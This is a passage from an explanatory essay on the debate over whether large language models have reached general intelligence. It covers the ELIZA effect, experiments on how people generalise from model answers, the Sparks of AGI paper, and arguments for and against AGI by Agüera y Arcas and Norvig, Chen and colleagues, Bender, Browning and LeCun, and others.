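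Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. The tendency to attribute understanding to a program because its language sounds human became known as the ELIZA effect. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe a similar "Chauncey Gardiner effect", named after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously only because he looks like someone they should take seriously. They warn against confusing fluency with intelligence, even though they believe AGI has arrived.

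ELIZA shows that a program can seem to understand when it does almost nothing, so the impression of understanding is weak evidence on its own. That doesn't mean language models also do almost nothing. They can translate sentences and write working web pages, which ELIZA could not, and anyone can check those results without relying on how the conversation felt. The ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute understanding to a program because of how it converses, explains Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient better than it explains David Chalmers's interest in GPT-3's range.

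How a chatbot is presented can strengthen the effect. The Yale Review essay points to chatbots' use of the word "I". In an experiment with 470 people, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing language models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. An opposite tendency, known as the AI effect, is to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

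### From performance to competence

Even someone who ignores the style and checks the answers can conclude too much from them. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, gave the example of chess programs, which beat every human player but cannot explain to a student why a type of move is good. They play better than people without having a person's full competence in chess.

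Two years later Brooks explained why people make this mistake. If a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, it is reasonable to ask them how to pay on the bus. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, they surely know whether a three-month-old baby can play and whether anyone can eat a Frisbee. In people these abilities go together, so one is good evidence of the others. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer any questions.

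Current language models easily answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions, so his example is out of date. But the inference he described can still go wrong if a model's abilities are correlated differently from a person's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

### An experiment on how people generalise

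Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, directly measured how people generalize from one of a model's answers to another. They recruited people online and gave each of them 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, the person estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

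Most random pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs about the model. People who see a model answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, learn little about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 judgements.

The judgements were predictable enough that, given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. Wrong answers changed beliefs more than right ones. When a model got an easy question right, people's expectations about a hard one changed little, but when it got the easy question wrong, they expected it to fail the hard one too.

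Vafa and colleagues then asked how well these beliefs fitted eight real models. They scored each belief with this formula:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will. Confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The number α sets how much the wrong answers matter. With α = 1, the formula suits someone who uses the model whenever they are more than 50% sure of it. With α = 99, it suits someone who has to be 99% sure, perhaps because the question is medical. These are some of the average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

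| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and last when they mattered a great deal. A stronger model can do worse if its successes lead people to trust it too far. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. A user has 100 questions of each type. After trying model A, the user gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. Model B does so well on the multivariable calculus that the user gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 100 wrong.

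The argument that this can happen is sound, but the evidence that it did happen with GPT-4 is weak. At the 99% level, almost the whole score comes from wrong answers, so 0.379 means that people would have had roughly 62% confidence in the answers GPT-4 got wrong. For Alpaca, a far weaker model, the figure is 61%. The comparison also relies on BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. The evidence that people generalise in a regular way is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the models, all of which are now old.

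Two findings fit Brooks's explanation. In a small extra test on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people predicted other people's answers better than they predicted language models' answers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people were also considerably better at predicting other people's choices than an AI's.

### Later experiments

To study why people misjudge AI, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people averaged 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants still expected it to fail on the hard problems, and seeing it solve one raised their expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one.

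In another part of the study, participants chose between a human and an AI for 60 problems and learned after each choice whether the one they picked had succeeded. The human was better at the easy problems and the AI at the hard ones, so the best plan was to use both. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that a humanlike appearance also leads people to assume that an AI's abilities are humanlike.

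These assumptions can also make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some parents saw mistakes a person might make, and others saw bizarre ones. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to articles, 39% of the parents who saw bizarre answers chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. A critic who reads GPT-3's story about a lawyer going to court in a bathing suit and concludes that the model can't do anything may be making the same mistake as an enthusiast who concludes too much from the unicorn story.

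People also carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to an unrelated one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The paper treats this as a failure to judge the new task afresh. A modest carry-over seems reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about the new task, but it could mislead people about a system with very uneven abilities.

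These experiments show how people use one answer to form expectations about others. None of them included questions about AGI, so it is a guess that the same habit led observers to infer general intelligence from a striking demonstration.

### A bar exam passed by a person and by a model

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which law graduates in the United States must pass to practise.

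An employer can use the graduate's exam result to predict many abilities that the exam never tested. The graduate can probably read an unfamiliar statute, notice when a client's story doesn't add up, remember next month what the client asked for, and admit when they don't know something. The exam doesn't need to test these abilities, because almost everyone who passes has them. It also relies on the assumption that candidates haven't memorised thousands of books, which may not hold for language models, according to The Yale Review essay.

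The model's bar exam score is evidence that it will do well on similar questions, and probably that it can explain legal rules clearly. An employer can't tell from the score alone whether the model will invent a court case, as early chatbots sometimes did, or whether it can keep track of a dispute for six months. The employer would have to test for each of these separately, though a newer model might pass every test.

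A model that passes the bar exam can probably also do well on a medical exam and discuss both in French, which nobody would expect of a new lawyer. Judging the model as if it were a person can therefore make it seem less broad than it is, as well as more dependable. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that models that pass such exams are not qualified lawyers or doctors, but still call the models general.

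### Who gains from announcing or denying AGI

The people who judged whether these systems were AGI often stood to gain from the answer. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that companies use the term to attract investment and public money and to avoid regulation. They attribute the definition of AGI as $100 billion in profit to a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, and say that promises of AGI helped win support for a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States.

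Researchers also have professional reasons to make results look impressive. A record benchmark score can get a paper into a leading conference, and companies usually announce a model with the tests on which it beats its rivals. Brooks adds that university and company press offices tend to drop the original claim's qualifications.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest that some critics deny AGI because they are committed to rival theories, especially the theory that intelligence requires explicit symbols and logical rules. They think others want to keep something special for human beings or fear AGI's effect on jobs and wages. They also list doubts about the tests, but that is a reason for disagreeing rather than a motive. Critics can also have a commercial interest. Hanna and Bender, for example, recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article.

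A person's motive for making a claim is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share that motive, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Motives are also not a very reliable guide to what people will say. Altman played down GPT-3, and Agüera y Arcas counted competitors' models as AGI along with Google's own.

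## The view that general intelligence has already arrived

Some researchers think language models are generally intelligent, even after allowing for selected samples and the persuasive effect of fluent prose. The best-known defences of this view are a Microsoft paper from March 2023, an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig from that October, and an article in *Nature* from February 2026. The claim grew stronger over those three years. The Microsoft paper called GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI, while the *Nature* article concluded that current models are AGI.

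### "Sparks" of AGI in GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Microsoft had it months earlier because it was building the model into its search engine, Bing. According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), a group of Microsoft researchers spent six months with an unrestricted version that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned for the public. This early version handled only text. The group, led by Sébastien Bubeck, described the model's abilities in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of about 155 pages. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits the group with making the claim of general intelligence explicit.

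*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* used "AGI" to mean a human-level system, The Decoder reported. Its first version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. BestHub's *Can GPT‑4 Be Considered Early AGI?* also quotes the statement's line that intelligence is more than "book learning" or "test‑taking smarts". AI researchers already knew the statement, and Legg and Hutter (2007) cite it in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*.

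The psychologist Linda Gottfredson had written the 1994 statement in response to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and class. Her statement also made claims about racial differences in IQ, and after critics pointed this out, Bubeck and colleagues removed the reference. Later versions of their paper say that intelligence has no generally agreed definition and covers a broad range of abilities rather than a single domain. The change made little difference to the experiments, which the team had chosen to cover the abilities listed in the 1994 statement.

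Bubeck explained in a podcast, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), that the team did not rely on standard benchmarks because GPT-4 might have been trained on the questions. BIG-bench, a large set of tests from Google, had a code hidden in its files so that people could tell whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 had learned the code. Tests written for people had a different problem. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website that offered mock Amazon programming interviews, but such interviews are meant for candidates who will remember the conversation the next day, and GPT-4 would not. So the team made up tasks that seemed unlikely to exist online.

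#### The experiments

The most famous task came from Bubeck's three-year-old daughter, who loved unicorns. He asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers by specifying shapes and positions in code. The drawing was crude, but it had a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had ever published a unicorn in TikZ.

In a follow-up test, according to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald, the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program to draw a unicorn again, which it did. GPT-4 could not see the picture, so it presumably had to work out from the code which shapes made up the head. This test was more informative than the original drawing because a model that had only memorised a drawing would struggle to pass it.

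The researchers also asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. It suggested putting the eggs on the book in three rows with space between them, then laying the laptop on top, screen down and keyboard up, as a flat surface for the next layer. The answer is sensible, even though GPT-4 has never handled physical objects. But it is a single answer that the researchers judged by reading it, and the *Sparks* paper contains many examples of this kind.

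The team asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Bubeck was so impressed that he found it hard to understand what he was chatting with. But the underlying proof is more than two thousand years old and appears in many textbooks, so GPT-4 may only have had to put a familiar argument into verse.

A harder problem concerned a function *g*. At one point in its proof GPT-4 had assumed that g(x) is greater than x², and that g(x) + g(y) is at most 2xy. It concluded that g(y) must be less than y². This is correct, because if g(y) were at least y², then

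$$g(x) + g(y) > x^2 + y^2 \ge 2xy,$$

which contradicts the assumption. (The last part holds because (x − y)² is never negative.) GPT-4 left this line out, although it is the trickiest part of the proof, and one reader of the paper called the step nonsense until others supplied what was missing. The researchers had marked the proof as correct. With the line missing, it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 had the reasoning or asserted something that happened to be true.

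To see whether GPT-4 could keep track of what other people believe, the team updated a test that psychologists use with children. Alice puts a photo in a shared online folder, and Bob moves it to another without telling her. Asked where Alice would look, GPT-4 correctly named the first folder. Bubeck said that a recent paper had put ChatGPT at about the level of a seven-year-old on such tests, and that he could not tell GPT-4 from an adult. The online folders were new, but the web contains many versions of the same story with boxes and baskets.

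GPT-4 could also use tools. The researchers told it that it could type commands such as SEARCH to look something up or CALC to do arithmetic, and it typed them when it needed to. Bubeck said it could even use tools he had invented, working only from a description. But the paper also reports that when the team supplied functions that worked backwards, such as one that joined pieces of text in reverse order, GPT-4 ignored their descriptions and used them as if they were the ordinary versions. This suggests that its skill with new tools depended partly on their resemblance to old ones.

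Bubeck hypothesized that predicting text could have produced these abilities because OpenAI had given GPT-4 such varied data that the only way to make sense of it all was to become intelligent. He admitted that this was "kind of a crazy sentence".

In support, he described an experiment in which his colleagues at Microsoft trained one network on systems of linear equations with three unknowns, and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The second network did much better, even though it had more to learn, and it could also solve systems with four or five unknowns, which the first could not. This is good evidence that varied data can push a network towards more general methods, but solving linear equations is a small part of intelligence.

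#### What GPT-4 could not do

Bubeck and colleagues also looked for weaknesses, and found that GPT-4 made up facts. For example, it gave the location of the McDonald's at Seattle's airport as gate C2, when it was at B3. It also made arithmetic mistakes that a schoolchild would avoid, and after it made a mistake, its later output tended to justify the error.

The researchers traced several of GPT-4's failures to a lack of planning, because it wrote one word at a time and could not work anything out beforehand. It did better on problems like 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 when prompted to write down every step. It then solved all the problems with numbers up to 40 and 90% of those with numbers up to 200. Developers have since trained models to write out their working at length before they answer, which has removed much of this weakness.

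The researchers also asked GPT-4 for a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order and still made sense. GPT-4's first line, about hearing a voice across the crowd, makes no sense in reverse. This is weaker evidence of poor planning, because the example in the researchers' prompt made no sense in reverse either.

Bubeck thought the most serious gaps were memory and learning. GPT-4 retained nothing between sessions, so a user who taught it a new tool one day would have to explain it again the next. When the interviewer suggested that GPT-4 was AGI only in a "lowercase" sense, Bubeck agreed, and said that adding memory and learning would make it AGI in capital letters. The 1994 definition, which the researchers had first chosen as their standard, also included learning from experience, so GPT-4 fell short of it however many good answers it gave.

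He also said that GPT-4 could not discover anything new, and that a proof of a theorem people did not know how to prove would be an unambiguous demonstration of discovery. AI has since proved such theorems many times.

#### The problem of checking

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments. Microsoft said that the public GPT-4 was less powerful than the version its team had used, so the public model's failures proved nothing about the earlier one. Marcus objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, so nobody could check whether the tasks were new to the model. His collaborator Ernest Davis told him that OpenAI had also begun to train on users' experiments, which could spoil a test once somebody had tried it. Marcus also thought the claim was too vague to test, since one might call a calculator or ELIZA an early and incomplete AGI too.

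Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, accused big companies of using research papers as publicity. He pointed out that *Sparks* describes its own approach as subjective and informal. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, said they chose the word "sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. Ece Kamar, a co-author, conceded to reporters that the behaviours were "not always consistent", according to WinBuzzer (2023).

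These objections matter less now for judging what language models can do, because anyone can use models far stronger than the early GPT-4. But the leading companies still keep most of their training data secret, so it remains hard to know whether a given task is new to a model.

### A general-purpose machine with many flaws

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but did not think this counted against calling them AGI. In their view, a machine without any of the models' flaws, including the ones humans share, would be a superintelligence. They compared the models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by modern standards but could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them according to a condition. Earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer could not, so people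 remember ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers did the same general kind of thing far better. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on ChatGPT and its rivals in the same way.

"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argues that language models were already general in five ways. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, and do many kinds of task, from summarising to customer support. Some handled images, sound, video and signals from robots as well as text. They worked in dozens of languages, and could translate between two languages even when the training data had no example translations between them. They could also follow instructions for tasks their makers had never thought of. In the essay's example, a user defines the made-up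 word "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, then asks for some, such as love and hate.

Most of the argument depends on this last ability. An engineer could cover a wide range of topics, tasks, media and languages by combining many narrow systems, but none of them would have been built to handle equiantonyms.

The essay also limits its claim to "information tasks" that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and whose results they can measure. It says the models were competent at nearly all such tasks that people can do. This leaves out manual work and any work that is hard to evaluate. So a model could be AGI in this sense without coming close to OpenAI's definition.

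One weakness of the ENIAC comparison is that general intelligence has no agreed mathematical definition. Alan Turing had already defined a general-purpose computer as one that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubted that Turing would have applied the idea of universality to intelligence at all. Without such a definition, people can agree on everything the 2023 models did and still disagree about whether those models were generally intelligent.

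#### Their answers to the critics

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also answered the critics whose motives they had questioned. They agreed with them that the tests needed improving.

They answered critics committed to rival theories of intelligence by distinguishing the claim that an AGI must have a certain design from the claim that a certain design won't work. Marcus, for example, argued that a robust AI would need machinery for manipulating symbols. They replied that if he meant nothing without such machinery could count as AGI, passing a good enough test should settle the matter, and anyone who thinks the test is too easy should improve it. If he meant that systems without it would fail, they argued, a system that succeeds proves him wrong.

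They added that neural networks can learn symbols for themselves, and that some arrangement of networks can carry out the same calculations as any computer program. But such a network could exist in principle and still be impossible to find by training. John Gabrieli Buchet of the Poggio Lab at MIT made this objection to a similar argument in a 2026 interview with Agüera y Arcas, who agreed with him.

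The essay responds to people who want intelligence to stay special to humans, or who fear AI's economic effects, by separating those concerns from the question of whether AGI exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig left consciousness out of their definition of AGI because nobody knows how to measure it, and finding it in a model would not change the model's score on any task. They also thought that people who feared for jobs and wages should argue about who benefits from the technology instead of denying that it exists.

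### Language as the gateway

In the same interview, Agüera y Arcas recalled that his team at Google was working on next-word prediction for phone keyboards in 2015. He knew nobody then who thought it would lead to general intelligence. He changed his mind in 2021, when he stayed up late talking with LaMDA. It was "really dumb" compared with later models, but it could write a short working program not in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a concept the user had just defined. He concluded that general intelligence would need only more scale and some adjustments.

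By 2026 he was describing language as an "AGI-complete" task, Musser reports. The term borrows from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it can also solve every other problem in the class. He thinks that because predicting text well takes knowledge of the world, a model that masters language can take on an open-ended range of tasks, and it can use other programs where it is weak.

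Human beings seem to be a counterexample, because people who lose their language after brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Language and reasoning are therefore at least partly separate in the brain. Agüera y Arcas replies that models have no such clean division. That may be true, but GPT-2 wrote fluently about unicorns with four horns, so a model can be good at language in the ordinary sense and still reason badly. For the theory to hold, mastering language has to mean something more demanding, close to the perfect prediction Ilya Sutskever had in mind. The theory does not specify how good a predictor has to be before it counts as general.

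Some early advocates of AGI disagree with him. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet, and would learn better than people do, from far less text. Ben Goertzel found that GPT-6 Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing only what Goertzel can do would not disqualify Astra under a definition that only requires matching people, though he did not say that it could do everything he can.

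Agüera y Arcas thinks that critics judge models more harshly than they judge people. If several people try a brain teaser, a few will get it wrong, and nobody decides that humans have no understanding of the world. When a model gets one wrong, critics often decide that it has no such understanding, and they may keep repeating the example after the error rate has fallen from nearly 100% to 1%. He accepts that models are surprisingly bad at some things most people find easy, but says that people are uneven too, and compares the two to keys whose teeth don't match.

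Agüera y Arcas thinks some problems remain unsolved. A model can now hold a text about as long as *The Lord of the Rings* in its short-term memory, and a few years ago some researchers hoped this would make long-term memory unnecessary. Agüera y Arcas says it has not, partly because models perform worse as their short-term memory fills up with instructions that no longer apply. In 2023, Bubeck gave the lack of memory as a reason not to capitalize "artificial general intelligence", but Agüera y Arcas treats it as a flaw in something that is already general.

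### The case in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made the most systematic argument that general intelligence has already arrived. Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. The paper started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It required both breadth, across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each.

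They then argued that people ask too much of machines. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, since even experts have gaps in their own fields, or the ability to do everything, which no person has. People's inability to control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, doesn't count against their intelligence. A machine also doesn't have to think like a human or be more intelligent than one. Chen told Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

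Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The second, expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels. They did not think general intelligence required the third, because very few people reach it and everyone else still counts as generally intelligent.

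Laid out in steps, with the disputed ones marked, the argument runs like this:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them can do everything.
2. General intelligence consists of breadth and depth of cognitive ability. It does not require a body, independent goals or efficient learning. **(Disputed.)**
3. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, and should judge machines by the same standard. **(Disputed.)**
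4. The best language models now show as much breadth and depth as people expect from one another, or more. **(Disputed.)**
5. General intelligence explains this performance better than memorisation or the recombining of old text. **(Disputed.)**
6. Therefore, the best language models have general intelligence.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation. A teacher who watches a student solve several unfamiliar problems concludes that the student understands the subject, because luck or memorised answers would be a worse explanation. The teacher can't see inside the student's head and could be wrong, but no single test has to settle the question. Chen and colleagues think the evidence about language models has built up in the same way.

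#### What general intelligence requires

Some critics think that a mind without a body can't be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues reply that people would happily attribute intelligence to an alien who communicates only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for years communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is the weakest example, since he grew up with a working body and could have learned from it. The philosopher Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it a bias towards humans when critics bring up human abilities that involve movement.

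Other critics say that an intelligent system must have goals of its own. Chen and colleagues compare language models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers, but only when asked. Such an oracle would be intelligent even though it never acted on its own initiative. This seems right about intelligence in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that language models meet definitions like OpenAI's, which require a system to work autonomously.

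Chen and colleagues give a less satisfying answer to the objection that language models need enormous amounts of data, while children learn a concept from a few examples. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. This shows that slow learning in the past doesn't make a system less skilled now. But the slower master can still take up bridge next month and remember the lessons, so the comparison doesn't show that a system can be generally intelligent if it learns little that lasts after training. Bubeck was bothered by this lack of lasting learning.

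#### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected a single standard for people and machines. He argued that when a person gives a clever answer, the listener's evidence includes knowing that it came from a human brain. Engineers built language models in a completely different way, so the same answer from a model supports a different conclusion. At least one published reply to Chen and colleagues makes a similar objection.

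Supporters of this view could answer that the alien on the radio also has an unknown kind of mind, and people would still judge it by its answers. Maudlin responds that an alien would presumably have evolved, somewhat as humans did. So the disagreement is partly about how much a system's origin should count once there is a lot of evidence about its behaviour.

#### Whether the models perform well enough, and why

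Critics who dispute the models' depth often point to hallucination, the tendency to state made-up things as fact. Chen and colleagues say that hallucination is becoming less common and that people also confidently assert false memories. A reader replied in the Daily Nous discussion that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This is a fair criticism of the models' reliability, but it counts less against their general intelligence, unless general intelligence includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.

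The best-known rival explanation for the models' success is that they are "stochastic parrots", which recombine pieces of their training data without understanding them. If so, they should fail on problems that are really new. According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), Chen and colleagues reply that models have solved unpublished mathematical problems and proved new theorems. Memorisation can't explain the proof of a new theorem, so this is much stronger evidence than anything in the *Sparks* paper. But it is mainly evidence about mathematics, and may not carry over to other subjects.

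Another objection is that language models have a model of words but not of the world. Chen and colleagues say that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. By this standard, a system has one if it can say what would happen to a glass dropped on a stone floor, and what would happen if the floor were covered in pillows. Critics who want something more, such as an inner simulation that works in every case, will think the standard is too low.

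#### From general intelligence to AGI

Someone could accept the whole argument and still deny that AGI has arrived. *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people use "AGI" for something more specific, as OpenAI does in its economic definition.

Chen and colleagues think such definitions measure how useful a product is rather than whether it is intelligent. In their view, companies ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or large profits because these are useful in a product, but nobody requires them of a person before calling that person intelligent.

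## The view that skilled output is not general intelligence

Critics who deny that AGI has arrived usually give several reasons. The blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) relays a summary by Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour at the University of Milan-Bicocca. According to Capraro, people who announce AGI have changed its definition, mistaken scores on fixed sets of test questions for an ability to handle novelty, and ignored that very different processes can produce the same output.

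These objections don't depend on one another. A machine could meet the original definition of AGI while working nothing like a mind, and a machine that understood language could still be too unreliable to meet it. Capraro's list omits an older objection, that a system that predicts text understands nothing, however good its output is.

### Prediction without understanding

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a paper about the risks of large language models. Bender and Gebru (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, start from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as sounds or written words, with meanings. A language model trains only on the forms. It has never shared a thought with a listener, so no intention to communicate lies behind its text, and neither does any model of the world or of the reader's mind. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people automatically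 interpret fluent language as somebody's attempt to tell them something. On this account the model just stitches together sequences of words it has seen, according to how probably they combine. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.)

Bender (2026) still illustrates the argument in lectures with a thought experiment that she and the linguist Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, though it has never seen an island. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them, and it handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has learned only which signals tend to follow which.

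The bear is no longer a good example, because language models now give sensible advice about bears. They can do so because people have written far more about bears and sticks than two islanders would. Bender can defend the argument by answering that the advice still means nothing to the model, but then no output could ever count against the argument.

The philosopher John Searle had argued along similar lines in 1980, imagining a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Ali Hasan complained that Chen and colleagues never address Searle's argument. They credit a system with a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in changed circumstances, and a good enough rulebook could do that too.

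Other slides by Bender describe generative AI as "definitely not" AGI. That conclusion also depends on the premise that general intelligence requires understanding in her sense. Gubrud's and OpenAI's definitions don't require such understanding, only that a machine can do the work.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, also disputes whether the 2021 description fits the technology. It argues that the description fits a Markov chain, a much simpler program that picks each word using only its current state, such as the last few words. Bender and Gebru knew the difference, and wrote that newer models take in far more context. But "stitching together" is a poor description of a network that can follow the definition of a word the user has just made up.

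#### A less sweeping version

Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, conceded much more in 2022. They wrote in *AI and the limits of language* that learning to predict text brings "some genuine understanding". A puzzle has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a model can't predict the right ones regularly without picking up some skill at puzzles. They compared such a model to a student who has mastered the jargon of a subject but can't do the lab work.

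Browning and LeCun attributed the limits of language models to language itself, which carries little information. People understand "the box was in the pen" because they already know about boxes, ink pens and playpens. Much of what people know is never put into words, such as how to surf or how an irregular object will move. Browning and LeCun therefore thought that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

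Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call Bender and Gebru's argument "prescriptive" when someone uses it to rule out AGI regardless of what a model can do. They would answer it as they answered Marcus, by saying that a good enough test should settle the matter. They would call Browning and LeCun's argument "empirical" because it predicts that a certain design won't work.

Some of Browning and LeCun's evidence for that prediction is now out of date. They said that models could remember only about a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it, and neither is true now. Their main prediction is harder to judge because it was about models trained on language alone, and companies now train most leading models on images and sound as well as text.

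#### Circular tests and known mechanisms

A test can settle the matter only if it is independent of the machine. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that tests of language models are not. Engineers optimise the models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so treating that text as evidence of thought is circular. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had partly conceded this when they wrote that developers often tune a model's training to the exact types of question on an exam.

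The objection works well against conversation as a test, but less well against tasks whose results can be checked independently. Salvaggio makes an exception for one such task, coding. Code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves "as if it can code" is hard to distinguish from one that codes. Salvaggio contrasts this with writing about police brutality, where a model can't draw on the experience of a baton in the back. But many of the tasks in definitions of AGI, such as engineering and mathematics, are more like coding than like writing from experience, so the exception applies to them too.

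Vannacci argued in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter to *Nature*, that Chen and colleagues were wrong to treat people and models as two black boxes. In Vannacci's view, we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas we can explain what a model does by the statistical optimisation of token prediction. To establish AGI, somebody would have to show that this mechanism can't fully explain the model's behaviour. Vannacci's longer account in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM* (2026), adds that a model's inner workings are enormously complex but not mysterious.

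It is hard to see how any machine could meet this requirement, because every machine's behaviour follows from its mechanism. People might fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, and nobody would then conclude that people had never understood anything. "Token prediction" also describes what the developers trained the network to do but leaves out what the network learned in order to do it, much as the fact that evolution favoured reproduction doesn't explain how people do long division.

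### The same answers by a different route

A more moderate objection is that output is evidence of intelligence, but two systems can give the same answers without having the same abilities. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus illustrate this with pigeons in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a letter they published in *Nature* in February 2026. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen. This was impressive, but it didn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else.

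The pigeon example is a fair reason not to infer too much from one result. But the pigeons had only one skill, and the case for AGI depends on models having a great many.

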